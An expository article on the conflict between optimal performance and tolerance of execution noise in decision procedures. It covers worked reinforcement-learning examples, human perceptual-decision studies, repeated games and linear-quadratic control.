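# Optimal performance and tolerance of execution noise in the decision procedures of learned agents

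## What does it mean for a decision procedure to be optimal but fragile?

A decision procedure is the rule by which an agent, such as a person, a thermostat, a robot or a computer program, turns what it observes into what it does. Theorists usually rank decision procedures by how well they perform when the agent carries them out exactly, and they call the best one optimal. Real agents seldom achieve this exactness, because hands shake, motors overshoot and chips round numbers off. A procedure that ranks first under perfect execution can rank much lower when small errors occur, in which case it is optimal but fragile.

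The difficulty is older than machine learning and occurs in ordinary engineering. In *Decision Uncertainty in Multiobjective Optimization*, Eichfelder, Krüger and Schöbel (2016) give the example of a calculation that calls for a board exactly 3.546 mm wide, which a workshop may be unable to produce. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski likewise note in *Robust Optimization* that an optimal solution may be hard to implement accurately, even when a computer has found it very accurately. Robust optimisation, which developed in response to such problems, is the branch of mathematics concerned with finding solutions that stay acceptable when the data or the execution are somewhat off.

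Trained AI agents may well have the same problem. An optimisation process finds their decision procedures by increasing a score. If that score comes from a setting where actions are always executed perfectly, nothing in the process discourages a procedure that works only under those conditions.

### Agents, policies and expected return

Most of the theory of trained agents comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. The chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in the field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), defines the agent as the learner and decision maker, and the environment as everything outside it. The agent repeatedly selects an action, and the environment responds each time with a new situation and a numerical reward.

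A Markov decision process is the mathematical form of this loop. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities*, write it as a list of six things:

- a set of states S, the situations that can occur
- a set of actions A
- a reward function R, which gives the reward for taking an action in a state
- a transition function P, which gives the probability of each next state after an action in a state
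- a distribution over starting states
- a discount factor γ, above 0 and at most 1

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count. A reward t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t, so with γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. With γ = 1, rewards count equally whenever they arrive.

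A policy, written π, is a function from situations to actions, or to probabilities of actions. Its expected return is the discounted sum of rewards, averaged over chance outcomes, or E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]. An optimal policy has the highest expected return. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, recall a standard theorem that some optimal policy is always deterministic, with one fixed action for each state. In the standard problem, the agent therefore doesn't need to randomize its actions. It also doesn't need to hedge against its own mistakes, because the theory assumes that it makes none.

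A trained agent's decision procedure consists of its policy and the machinery that runs it: the stored numbers of a neural network, the chip that multiplies them, the routine that picks an action from the output, and the motor or software tool that carries the action out. Implementation noise, or execution noise, is any difference between what the procedure prescribes and what this machinery computes or does.

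### Two paths beside a drop

A small example shows the conflict. An agent has to cross a field by one of two paths. The short path takes 5 steps and runs beside a drop, and the long path takes 9 steps and stays well away from it. Each step gives a reward of −1, and γ = 1. With perfect execution, the short path is worth −5 and the long one −9, so the optimal policy is to take the short path.

Now let each step on the short path slip with probability e, independently of the others. A trip with any slip in it pays a single charge of 100, however many slips there were (a rescue fee, say). Slips on the long path cost nothing. The chance of five clean steps is (1 − e)^5, so the chance of paying the fee is 1 − (1 − e)^5, and the short path is worth

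−5 − 100(1 − (1 − e)^5).

The long path is still worth −9. The two paths have equal value when the expected fee is 4. This happens when (1 − e)^5 = 0.96, so e is about 0.8%.

| Chance of a slip at each step | Short path | Long path | Better path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5.0 | −9.0 | short |
| 0.5% | −7.5 | −9.0 | short |
| 1% | −9.9 | −9.0 | long |
| 5% | −27.6 | −9.0 | long |
| 10% | −46.0 | −9.0 | long |

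For a small error rate e per step, the chance of at least one slip is close to 5e, so the detour becomes the better choice when e exceeds about 4/(5 × 100), or 0.8%. This threshold is the length of the detour divided by the product of the number of exposed steps and the penalty. An agent that places its foot correctly 99 times in 100 should therefore take the detour. A penalty of 1,000 would lower the threshold to roughly 0.08%. How small an error rate must be to do no harm thus depends on the task at least as much as on the agent.

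The example is a simplified version of cliff walking, a teaching exercise in which an agent crosses a grid with a cliff along one side. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) uses the exercise to contrast two learning algorithms, Q-learning and SARSA. Both estimate Q(s, a), the expected return after taking action a in state s. Both commonly learn while acting "ε-greedily", which means that with a small probability ε the agent takes a random action to explore, instead of the one with the highest estimate. Q-learning moves its estimate towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), which assumes the best possible action at the next state s′. SARSA moves its estimate towards r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next, even if it is random. Q-learning learns the route along the edge, where the agent occasionally falls off during learning, while SARSA learns a longer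 route further from the cliff.

*An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) shows the same split in simulations with ε = 0.3 and explains that walking right above the cliff is optimal only if all later actions are optimal too. Neither algorithm is wrong, because they solve different problems. SARSA's longer route is worth the extra steps only while the agent still takes random actions. If the designer shrinks ε to zero on a suitable schedule, SARSA's estimates converge to the same optimal values as Q-learning's.

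### Price, gain and frontier

Some notation makes the conflict measurable. The nominal value of a policy, J0(π), is its expected return when the agent carries it out exactly. Its value under noise, Je(π), is its expected return when the agent carries it out with noise of level e. Let π0 be the policy with the highest J0, and πe the policy with the highest Je. Then:

- the price of robustness is J0(π0) − J0(πe), the nominal value given up by choosing the policy that is best under noise
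- the gain from robustness is Je(πe) − Je(π0), the value under noise won by that same choice

At e = 5%, the loss in the two-path example is −5 − (−9) = 4, and the gain is −9 − (−27.6) = 18.6. Below the crossing at 0.8%, the same path is best on both measures, so the loss and gain are both zero. Just above the crossing, the loss jumps to 4 while the gain is close to zero. An engineer therefore learns very little from the loss without the gain.

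These definitions follow *The price of multiobjective robustness*, in which Schöbel and Zhou-Kangas (2021) ask how much a decision maker loses in nominal quality and gains in robustness by moving from a non-robust solution to a robust one. The only difference is that they measure robustness by the worst case over a set of scenarios, whereas Je is an average over random errors. In *On Computing and Pricing of Adjustable Robust Chemical Process Designs*, Schwientek, Teichert and colleagues (2025) likewise use "price of robustness" for the performance that a robust chemical plant design loses in the nominal scenario.

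The literature does not define the price of robustness consistently, and the choice of definition can change the figure considerably. In *A Largest Empty Hypersphere Metaheuristic for Robust Optimisation with Implementation Uncertainty*, Hughes, Goerigk and Wright (2018) minimise a bumpy polynomial in two variables, each between −1 and 4. The nominal optimum lies at (2.8, 4.0), with a value of −20.8. If execution can displace the chosen point by up to 0.5 in any direction, the point with the best worst case lies at about (−0.18, 0.29), almost at the other end of the square, with a worst-case value of about 4.3. Hughes and colleagues call the difference between these two optimal values, about 25, the price of robustness. But that figure compares a value without execution errors to a value with them. The polynomial's nominal value at the robust point is roughly −0.6, so on the definition above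 the price is about 20. The remaining 5 is the amount by which the worst execution error raises the value at the robust point.

The same bookkeeping works in general. The total loss that noise inflicts on the optimal policy, J0(π0) − Je(π0), is always the sum of three amounts:

- the price, J0(π0) − J0(πe)
- the loss that the robust policy itself suffers from noise, J0(πe) − Je(πe)
- the gain, Je(πe) − Je(π0)

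For the two paths at e = 5%, the identity gives 22.6 = 4 + 0 + 18.6. A policy's collapse under noise does not show that a more robust policy was available. If every path across the field ran beside the drop for its whole length, the shortest would still be the best, it would lose just as much under noise, and the price and gain would both be zero. Optimal performance conflicts with noise tolerance only if some other policy does better under noise and worse without it, and an example is not enough to prove when this must happen.

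With more than two policies, an agent may be able to choose one between the extremes. A third path might take 7 steps, 2 of them beside the drop. Its nominal value is −7, and at e = 5% its value under noise is −7 − 100(1 − 0.95²), about −16.8. The long path is still the best under noise, so adding the third path doesn't change how much nominal value the most robust choice gives up or how much it gains under noise. But compared with the short path, the third path gives up only 2 units of nominal value and gains almost 11 under noise. The robustness-performance frontier consists of the policies that no other policy beats on one measure without losing on the other. The short, long and third paths are all on it. An 11-step path with one exposed step is not, because the 9-step path is better on both measures.

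Which point on the frontier to choose is a matter of preference. Schöbel and Zhou-Kangas discuss one sensible method, light robustness, which first sets how much nominal quality can be given up and then takes the most robust solution within that limit. Someone willing to give up 2 units would choose the 7-step path.

### Where the noise gets in

In the example, the noise affects how the feet move, but noise can affect a trained agent in more ways. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a collection of over sixty simulated tasks for testing agents under disturbance, distinguishes disruption of what the agent observes, of the action it takes, and of the environment itself.

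Observation noise comes from imprecise or delayed sensors. The agent receives a distorted version of the true state s, so the policy prescribes the right action for the wrong state. Whether this is implementation noise is debatable, since the policy responded correctly to its input. It counts if the sensor is part of the machinery that runs the policy. Late noise enters after sensing, while the agent is combining evidence or later, and research on human decisions treats it separately.

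Gu and colleagues do not look inside the agent, but errors arise there too. A neural network is a long series of multiplications by stored numbers, called weights, which training has adjusted. Operators often store the weights with fewer digits than training used. Memory faults can flip a bit, and analogue chips add some noise to each operation. A disturbed weight stays wrong at every step until somebody repairs it, whereas a slip of the foot is over after one step.

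Noise can also enter when the agent chooses an action, which can be slightly confusing because many policies are random by design. If a policy prescribes "left" with probability 0.7 and "right" with probability 0.3, then going right three times in ten is faithful execution. If the designer intends the agent to take the top-ranked action but the selection routine sometimes returns another, that is noise. The random moves of an ε-greedy learner are noise in this sense, even though the designer added them deliberately. The same ambiguity affects language models, which usually produce text by drawing each word at random from a weighted list of candidates.

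The last source of noise is the execution of the action in the world. Xu and colleagues name noisy actuators, limited power and outright failure as causes. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) adds an example without actuators, in which a program recommends a medicine and the patient refuses it, forgets it or takes too much. When an agent acts through software, a request may time out, a click may land on the wrong button, or a command may run twice.

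The form of an error matters as well as its place. Tessler and colleagues distinguish between errors in which another action replaces the intended one with probability α, and errors in which the environment receives a blend of (1 − α) times the intended action plus α times a disturbance. They compare the replacement to a sudden push and the blend to a constant force. Timing matters too, and Gu and colleagues allow disturbances to occur at each step or once per episode. Suppose that in the two-path example the ground is wet on 5% of days, that a walker on the short path always slips on those days, and that nobody slips on dry ones. The short path is then worth −5 − 0.05 × 100 = −10, and the gain from taking the long one shrinks from 18.6 to 1. An error rate of 5% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what it is a percentage of, such as steps or days.

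### Wrong models and deliberate attacks

Two problems are easy to confuse with implementation noise. The first is a wrong model of the world. Hughes and colleagues make the usual distinction between parameter uncertainty, where the decision maker does not know the data exactly, and implementation uncertainty, where the decision maker cannot carry out the decision with full accuracy. If an agent's map shows a solid path where a stretch has crumbled away, the agent will fall every time, even with perfect footing. A better map would prevent those falls, but not falls caused by an unsteady leg.

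The distinction concerns causes, however, and does not always correspond to a mathematical difference. Suppose that with probability e a stray action b replaces the intended action a. The next state is then s′ with probability (1 − e)P(s′ | s, a) + eP(s′ | s, b), which is another transition function. Tessler and colleagues prove a general version of this for their replacement model, showing that it is a special case of planning under an uncertain model of the world. They also point out that a robot heavier than its designers assumed behaves as if something were pushing against it. An agent whose model contains the right value of e has in effect already accounted for its own execution errors, and whether any of the conflict then remains requires a separate argument.

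Fragility under random noise also differs from vulnerability to deliberate attack, because an attacker picks the moment and direction that do the most harm. An attacker allowed one push per trip would use it every time on the short path and bring the path's value to −105, compared with −27.6 under random slips at 5%. Xu and colleagues observe that existing work nonetheless models natural action errors as an adversary who manipulates actions to minimise the return. This gives a worst-case guarantee, but may be far more cautious than a noisy motor requires. The return given up to guard against an adversary is therefore a different quantity from the return given up to guard against noise, even when papers use the same term for both.

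### Two questions about trained agents

The two-path example shows that trained agents could face this conflict, as people appear to in some experiments, but not whether they do or how large it is. Early results give some reason to doubt that they do. *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection* (2022) reports that all the simulated control agents tested, including those with no special training for robustness, tolerated disturbed actions to some degree and were more susceptible to disturbed observations and dynamics. Tessler and colleagues found that agents they had trained against bad execution performed better even when nothing disturbed them. Taken literally, this would make the loss in nominal value from robustness negative, which is impossible because no policy can have a higher nominal value than the optimal one. The likely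 explanation is that training rarely finds the optimal policy. A comparison between two trained agents therefore reflects how well each training method searched as well as any conflict between the goals, and much of the work is in separating the two.

Where optimal performance and tolerance of noise do conflict, engineering can sometimes remove the conflict without changing the policy. In the example, the short path would become best again with boots that bring the slip rate below 0.8%, a railing, or a net that reduces the penalty for a fall from 100 to 10 (with the net, the short path would be worth about −7.3 at a slip rate of 5%). But each of these requires extra hardware, computation or time, and the detour adds only four steps.

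## Do people face the same conflict?

Psychologists have looked for this conflict in perceptual tasks, where they can compare people's judgements with a calculated correct answer. In statistical theory, equally reliable pieces of evidence should get equal weight. But people asked to average a group of shapes, colours or faces tend to give less weight to the unusual items, a tendency called robust averaging. Although this discards useful information, Li, Herce Castañón and colleagues (2017) argue in *Robust averaging protects decisions from noise in neural computations* that it is a sensible policy for a brain that makes random errors while combining the evidence.

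### Averaging eight tilts

Li and colleagues recruited 24 observers, who each judged 2,048 images over two sessions about a week apart. Each image showed eight gratings (small striped patches) in a ring around a central one. The observer decided whether the average tilt of the ring was clockwise or counter-clockwise of the central grating, and was then told whether the answer was right. The true average was 10° or 20° to either side, and the tilts varied around it with a standard deviation of 8° or 16°. In one session the central grating kept the same orientation for 128 trials at a time. In the other it changed on every trial, which made the task harder. Three observers scored below 60%, and the analysis covers the remaining 21.

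In both sessions, tilts close to the central grating influenced the observers' choices more than tilts far from it. To describe this, Li and colleagues used a model that turns the eight tilts X₁ to X₈, measured from the central grating, into a single decision value:

DV = Σ sign(Xᵢ)|Xᵢ|^k

A positive decision value (DV) favours "clockwise" and a negative one "counter-clockwise". In the model, the probability of a "clockwise" answer is 1/(1 + e^(−DV/s)), where s represents late noise. When s is small, the sign of DV almost always determines the answer, and when s is large, the two answers are almost equally likely.

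With k = 1, the decision value is the sum of the tilts. The sign of that sum is the correct answer by definition, so an observer with k = 1 and no noise would never make a mistake. With k below 1, large tilts count for less than their size warrants. For example, three gratings at +4°, +4° and −9° sum to −1°, so the correct answer is counter-clockwise. With k = 0.5, the model adds the square roots of the tilts, keeping their signs, and gets 2 + 2 − 3 = +1, which gives the wrong answer, clockwise.

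The observers' best-fitting values of k were below 1 on average in both sessions, so people compress large tilts. Li and colleagues then simulated the task with many combinations of k and s. As late noise grew, accuracy fell, and so did the value of k that gave the highest accuracy. When late noise was high, a model with k below 1 made fewer errors than the model that adds the tilts correctly.

There is a dull explanation for this result, which Li and colleagues had to rule out. If the largest possible tilt counts as 1, every other tilt is a fraction, and the square root of a fraction is bigger than the fraction itself. Lowering k therefore increases the decision value across the board, and any increase in the signal helps against a fixed amount of noise. Averaged over all possible tilts, the increase is a factor of

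g = 2/(1 + k),

which is 1.33 for k = 0.5. They therefore compared each compressing model with a linear one whose inputs they had multiplied by g. The compressing model still did better under high late noise.

With the overall gain held equal in this way, the square-root rule did better because it enlarges tilts below about 25° and shrinks those above. It treats a tilt of 10° as about 16°, 20° as 22.5°, and 40° as only 32°. Most tilts in the experiment were below 25°, so the typical decision value ended up further from zero, where noise is less likely to change its sign. When Li and colleagues simulated tilts spread evenly over the whole range, the advantage over the gain-matched linear model disappeared.

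In this task, compression probably does little to reduce a noiseless observer's accuracy. Li and colleagues redrew each set of tilts until its average and spread were within 1° of the intended values, and they excluded images with any tilt beyond 45°. Within those limits, the square-root rule gives the right answer for every image. The rule fails near a tie, as with the three gratings above, and the experiment has no near-ties. Without noise, only compression with k below about 0.3 could lead to a wrong answer. The experiment is therefore clearer evidence of a gain from robustness than of a loss of accuracy from compression.

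The human data agree with the simulations, but the evidence is weaker. Li and colleagues estimated k and s from half of each person's trials and used them to predict accuracy on the other half. In the harder session, people with lower k were more accurate. In the easier session, this held only among people with high estimated late noise. Both results are statistically significant, but they are correlational and come from only 21 people.

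### The fixed-range argument

The control for gain assumes that an agent has a limited range of signal to distribute, and this assumption matters a great deal for machines. Accuracy under late noise depends on the size of the decision value relative to the noise, so multiplying the decision value by ten while the noise stayed the same would have the same effect as cutting the noise by a factor of ten. With unlimited gain, noise would stop mattering and the plain sum would be best again. Compression is therefore worth its distortion only if the range is limited. Li and colleagues justify the limit by suggesting, for example, a ceiling on the total firing rate of a population of neurons.

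In *Optimal utility and probability functions for agents with finite computational precision*, Juechems, Balaguer and colleagues make the same argument about money. Their simulated agent chooses between two gambles, each offering an amount x with probability p. It converts both numbers to internal values between 0 and 1, multiplies them, and compares the products, with some noise added at this last step. The conversion that earns the most is a straight line when there is no noise, but with noise it is a curve that exaggerates differences between small values and shrinks differences between large ones. The curve makes the agent rank some pairs of gambles wrongly, but it also widens the gap between the products in many close comparisons. When there is noise, the agent gains more from the wider gaps than it loses from the wrong rankings.

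Compression helped here even though the amounts and probabilities were spread evenly, whereas it didn't help in the simulation with evenly spread tilts. This is probably because the agent compares products, and products of two evenly spread fractions bunch up near zero (half of them are below about 0.19). The best distortion can even reverse direction. Li and colleagues cite an experiment on averaging evenly distributed numbers in which the best k under high late noise was above 1. Juechems and colleagues add that their result requires roughly bell-shaped noise and that uniform noise would give another pattern. Under late noise, the best distortion is therefore whichever one puts the limited signal where the task requires it, which isn't always compression.

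A digital system can avoid the limit by using more binary digits. Each additional digit halves the rounding step, so 8 digits divide a range into 256 levels and 16 digits into 65,536. If rounding errors spoil decisions, a designer can add digits, but this uses more memory, energy and time. The limit returns if the designer is unwilling to use those resources, or if the noise enters somewhere that extra digits don't affect. A motor has a maximum force and an analogue circuit has a maximum voltage, so neither can keep strengthening its signal to outweigh the noise. If the noise grows in proportion to the signal, a stronger signal doesn't reduce the noise's relative size.

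Even for brains, the limit is assumed more than measured. *Endogenous precision of the number sense* states that the nature of the resource constraining neural encoding is unclear.

### Selective integration

A second human bias does more visible harm. Tsetsos, Moran and colleagues (2016), in *Economic irrationality is optimal during noisy decision making*, showed people two streams of bars side by side and asked which stream was taller on average. In the first experiment, 28 people saw nine pairs of bars per trial, at 400 milliseconds a pair. Without noise, the best method is to add up each stream and compare the totals. Tsetsos and colleagues propose that people instead use selective integration, in which the taller bar of each pair counts in full and the shorter bar's height is multiplied by 1 − w, so nothing is lost when w = 0.

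With w = 0.5, the shorter bar in each pair is halved, which can lead to the wrong choice. Suppose one stream has heights 4, 4 and 1, and the other has 3, 3 and 5. The second is taller overall, by 11 to 9. After halving, the totals are 8.5 for the first stream and 8 for the second. The first is now ahead because it has the taller bar in two of the three pairs.

Selective integration can also produce circular preferences. Suppose A has the heights 1, 2, 3, B has 3, 1, 2, and C has 2, 3, 1. Each adds up to 6, but A is higher than B in two of the three pairs, and with w = 0.5 it wins by 5.5 to 4.5. By the same arithmetic, B beats C and C beats A. Economists call such preferences intransitive and consider them a textbook case of irrationality, because someone who will always pay a little to swap one option for the next can lose money indefinitely.

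People showed this pattern. On circular trials in the first experiment, they chose the stream with more winning bars 61% to 63% of the time, although the averages were equal. A fourth experiment repeated one set of three streams many times for each of 21 people, and 11 of them had significantly intransitive preferences. A stricter statistical test found only three, so the count depends on the test, although Tsetsos and colleagues consider the stricter one too conservative for their data. The bias towards frequent winners remained when the bars were slowed to one pair per second, so haste does not explain it.

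In simulations, w = 0 gave the highest accuracy when there was no late noise, and the best value of w rose as late noise increased. This is again because selective integration enlarges the typical difference between the options. A pair of bars with heights 5 and 4 adds 1 to the difference between the totals if both count in full, and 3 if the shorter one counts half. The larger difference usually favours the correct stream, and late noise is less likely to reverse it.

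Early noise has the opposite effect. If the agent misperceives the bars, it often halves the wrong one, and the best w moves back towards zero. A distortion that protects against errors at one stage can thus amplify errors from another, so knowing an agent's total noise is not enough to choose a robust procedure for it.

Tsetsos and colleagues also estimated w and late noise for each of the 93 participants in their four experiments. The two were correlated in every experiment, with coefficients between 0.52 and 0.81. When they simulated data without this link, they found no correlation, so the fitting method probably did not create the one in the participants' data. Cao and Tsetsos (2022), in *Clarifying the role of an unavailable distractor in human multiattribute choice*, found the same relationship, with a rank correlation above 0.43, in older data from 144 people choosing between gambles.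 We would expect this relationship if people with noisier brains relied more on the protective distortion.

Tsetsos and colleagues also acknowledge the fixed-range assumption. Amplifying both streams equally and strongly enough could cancel late noise and outperform selective integration. They set this possibility aside because organisms have limited energy and computing capacity.

### Blindness to one's own noise

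If people choose protective distortions because of their late noise, we might expect them to have some sense of how noisy they are. Herce Castañón, Moran and colleagues tested this in six experiments and found that people behave as if the noise did not exist (*Human noise blindness drives suboptimal cognitive inference*, 2019). Several of these researchers had worked on the studies above, so the finding doesn't come from a rival group.

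The task was again to judge the average tilt of eight gratings, this time relative to horizontal. Herce Castañón and colleagues made it harder in two ways. In some images the gratings were faint, which made each tilt hard to see (encoding noise). In others they were clear but pointed in very different directions, which made the tilts hard to combine (integration noise). Each change lowered accuracy by about 12%, so observers who knew their own error rates should have treated the two alike.

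On some trials, a cue indicated a 75% chance that the answer lay on one side. People relied on the cue more when the gratings were faint, as they should, but less when the tilts varied, even though they made just as many errors. When they rated their confidence in another experiment, it was well above their accuracy with varied tilts. In a third experiment, they could decline to answer and still have a 75% chance of being marked correct. They declined less often with varied tilts than with faint gratings.

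Neither noticing the variation nor getting feedback removed the blindness. People could tell varied images from uniform ones about three-quarters of the time, but they still underused the cue on trials where they did so correctly. They also used it no more than they did with clear, uniform gratings when the level of variation stayed constant for a whole block and they got feedback after each trial. A model that allows for encoding noise but not integration noise fitted their choices better than one that allows for both. Herce Castañón and colleagues say they do not know why people are blind to this noise, but suggest that allowing for every source of noise might take too long, or that people might need longer than an experiment to discover their own limits.

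### Adaptation or by-product?

These findings can be reconciled, because a habit can protect people against noise they don't know about. Evolution or years of practice could have set k and w to useful values, and the correlations across individuals fit that idea. The blindness experiments make it less likely that people adjust these values deliberately or quickly.

Li and colleagues' data support this reading. Estimated late noise was higher in the session where the central grating kept changing, so observers who tuned their compression to their noise should have compressed more there. But the fitted values of k did not differ between the two sessions. People seem to adapt to other features of a task. Juechems and colleagues report that their participants' distortions changed as the theory predicts, but they manipulated the certainty of the outcomes, not the participants' noise.

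Robust averaging may also have nothing to do with late noise. Ni and Stocker (2023), in *Efficient sensory encoding predicts robust averaging*, show that it emerges from optimal averaging if the senses represent common values more precisely than rare ones. Their model fits several existing data sets, including some on orientation. *Ensemble averaging* gives a simpler explanation: neurons that respond best to the middle of a distribution collect more signal than neurons tuned to its edges, so the middle carries more weight as soon as the brain pools their activity. On both accounts, protection against late noise would be a side effect.

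The bias is fairly well established, although Li and colleagues mention one failure to replicate it. *Robust averaging of emotional faces and its association with psychotic-like experiences* reports it in 206 people who averaged facial expressions, but only when the faces differed a lot. The explanation is much less settled. The experiments provide good evidence that such distortions help a noisy decision maker with a limited range, but weaker evidence that people have them for that reason. The best evidence for adaptation is that distortion and noise are correlated, but a third factor, such as poor attention, might raise both. An experiment that increased people's late noise and measured whether their distortion changed in response would be more convincing.

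Another complication is that the noise may not be an error. *Noise in Cognition* (Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that much of the variability in human behaviour arises in cognitive computations rather than in the senses or muscles. Slips of the finger would affect all choices equally, but people reverse their choice on a second encounter about 25% of the time when two gambles have similar expected values, and only around 2% to 5% of the time when one gamble is clearly better in every respect.

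Sanborn and colleagues propose that this variability, usually seen as a side effect of unreliable neurons, is part of how the brain reasons. Exact reasoning about probabilities is too demanding for any brain, so the brain may approximate it by drawing random samples of possible explanations. This proposal accounts for some odd properties of the noise, for instance that successive errors resemble each other and that very large changes are more common than in a bell curve. Researchers have yet to work out how it applies to choices between gambles, the source of much of the evidence for intransitive preferences.

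If they are right, some of what the earlier studies call late noise comes from people correctly following a random procedure, and removing it would make people's reasoning worse. Researchers would also need to redo the calculations of how much compression or selective integration helps, because those calculations assume that errors are independent from one moment to the next.

### What would make it the same conflict in a machine

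The calculations in this section don't depend on neurons. In each of them, an agent combines several inputs into a decision value, noise disturbs the value during or after this step, and the agent cannot make the signal larger without limit. One rule then has the highest expected return at zero noise, and another does at some positive level. A trained agent that meets these conditions faces the same conflict, whether its noise comes from an analogue chip, a worn motor or a deliberately random choice of action. An agent that can make the noise negligible by using a few more binary digits does not face this conflict, even if its errors closely resemble human ones.

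The formal match does not explain how a trained agent would arrive at the robust rule. People may have evolved theirs, but an artificial network can acquire one only if the noise, or something that acts like it, is present while it learns, as it is for networks trained with internal noise. Engineers have one advantage over Herce Castañón and colleagues' observers, because they can run the same input through a machine a thousand times, count the errors, and build the measured rate into training.

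## When must optimality and tolerance of noise conflict?

Optimality and noise tolerance conflict at noise level e exactly when no policy has both the highest nominal value J0 and the highest value under noise Je. The price of robustness and the gain are then both positive, because if the price were zero, πe would also have the highest nominal value, and if the gain were zero, π0 would also have the highest value under noise.

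### Small errors in finite problems

In many problems, the conflict disappears once the noise is small enough. One example is a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions and a discount factor γ below 1, where at each step a random action replaces the prescribed one with probability e. The noisy problem is itself a Markov decision process, so at each noise level, some deterministic policy is optimal. There are only finitely many deterministic policies. Ten states with four actions each allow 4^10, or about a million.

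Suppose that one of these policies has the highest J0, and let Δ be its lead over the runner-up. Noise can erode this lead only gradually. Until the first slip, a noisy run is the same as a clean one. After a slip at step t, the two can differ by at most γ^t D/(1 − γ), where D is the difference between the highest and lowest reward for a single step. The chance that the first slip comes at any particular step is at most e, so noise changes the value of any policy by at most

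e(1 + γ + γ² + …) × D/(1 − γ) = eD/(1 − γ)².

In the worst case, the leader loses this much and a rival gains this much. The leader therefore stays best as long as

e < Δ(1 − γ)²/(2D).

The true threshold is usually higher than this guaranteed one, because the calculation assumes that every slip does as much damage as possible. But the formula shows that a close runner-up, a heavy penalty or a long horizon makes a problem fragile. With D = 1, Δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the guarantee covers only error rates below 5 in a million. The threshold in the two-path example was much higher, at 0.8%, partly because the trip takes only a few steps.

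However, several policies often tie for the highest J0. J0 depends only on the situations the agent reaches when it executes its policy exactly. If the agent never leaves its route, policies that differ only in what they prescribe for a spot two metres to the left have the same J0. With noise, the agent sometimes ends up at that spot, so their returns can differ. For small e, the best policy under noise is still one of the tied policies, so choosing it does not reduce J0. A designer who chooses a different one loses return under noise without improving J0. An agent trained where every action succeeds could easily learn such a policy, since it has no experience of what follows a slip.

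### Long horizons and repeated games

As γ approaches 1, the guaranteed threshold shrinks to zero. If only the long-run average matters, there may be no threshold. The standard example is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect in each round. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

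A player who follows tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. Two such players always cooperate and average 3 per round. No strategy does better than this against a tit-for-tat partner in the long run.

Now suppose each player makes the opposite of the intended move with probability e. After the first mistake, the players take turns defecting, so each gets 5 and 0 alternately. A second mistake either restores cooperation or leads to mutual defection, which lasts until a third mistake. Over a long game, the four combinations of moves occur equally often, and the average payoff is (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25. This holds for any e strictly between 0 and 1, however small.

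A smaller error rate only delays the decline. The expected payoff in round t is

2.25 + (1 − 2e)^t − 0.25(1 − 2e)^(2t).

With e = 1%, this is 2.99 in the first round, 2.58 in round 50 and 2.38 in round 100. With e = 0.1%, the decline takes about ten times as long. Discounting restores the earlier guarantee, because a player who cares mainly about the next hundred rounds loses little from a mistake rate of one in ten thousand.

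The usual remedy is generous tit-for-tat, in which a player sometimes responds to a defection by cooperating. Frozen Evolution, a website on evolutionary biology, credits this strategy to Nowak and Sigmund (1992) and gives a forgiveness rate of 30%. A much higher rate would give partners a reason to defect. A partner who defects once gets 5 instead of 3, a gain of 2. If the player retaliates, the partner gets 0 instead of 3 in the next round. With forgiveness rate g, the expected loss is 3(1 − g), which is at least 2 only if g is no more than 1/3.

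With g = 1/3, the long-run averages are as follows.

| Player and partner | No errors | 1% errors |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat with tit-for-tat | 3.00 | 2.25 |
| Generous with generous | 3.00 | 2.97 |
| Tit-for-tat with a constant defector | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Generous with a constant defector | 0.67 | 0.69 |

Without errors, tit-for-tat and generous tit-for-tat score the same unless some partners always defect, so the conflict comes from those partners. Suppose a designer must choose one strategy for all players, and 10% of the partners they meet always defect while the rest use the chosen strategy. Generosity then lowers the average score without errors from 2.80 to 2.77, but with 1% errors it raises the average from 2.13 to 2.74. At this error rate, tit-for-tat is better only if more than about two-thirds of partners always defect.

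### Continuous choices

The argument from small errors also requires a finite number of policies. A steering angle can take any value within its range, so the best angle may shift as soon as e rises above zero. In a smooth problem, the nominal value is flat at its peak, so a small shift in the policy lowers it only by an amount proportional to the square of the shift. If the shift is proportional to the noise, halving the noise cuts this loss to a quarter.

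In some continuous problems, the best policy doesn't move at all. The linear-quadratic regulator, a standard model in control engineering, is one of them. A controller observes the state x, a list of numbers such as positions and speeds, and issues a command u. The next state is

Ax + Bu + w,

where A and B are fixed matrices and w is random noise with an average of zero. The controller tries to minimise the long-run average of a quadratic cost, which grows with the square of the deviations and of the commands. The optimal command is Kx, where K is a fixed matrix. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* that this optimal controller does not depend on the statistics of the noise.

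Now suppose the actuator adds a random error to every command, with mean zero and independent of the state. The error has the same effect as extra w, so the same K is still optimal. The cost goes up, perhaps by a lot, but no other controller would do better. Designing for the noise therefore neither sacrifices nor improves performance at any noise level.

### Optimal control with no guaranteed margin

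The result is very different if the actuator is slightly too strong and the controller cannot observe the whole state. The standard solution for partial observation is the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller, named after its linear system, quadratic cost and Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise. Its Kalman filter estimates the state from noisy measurements and past commands, and its regulator multiplies that estimate by a matrix to get the next command. If the model is right, no other controller has a lower expected cost.

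Engineers describe tolerance of execution errors with stability margins. A system is stable if deviations die out. The gain margin is the range of factors by which the actuator's effect can be multiplied before the system becomes unstable. The phase margin is the delay the system can tolerate, expressed in degrees of an oscillation. When the controller observes the whole state in continuous time, the optimal regulator is guaranteed, under standard assumptions, to tolerate any actuator strength above half the nominal value, or a phase shift of up to 60 degrees.

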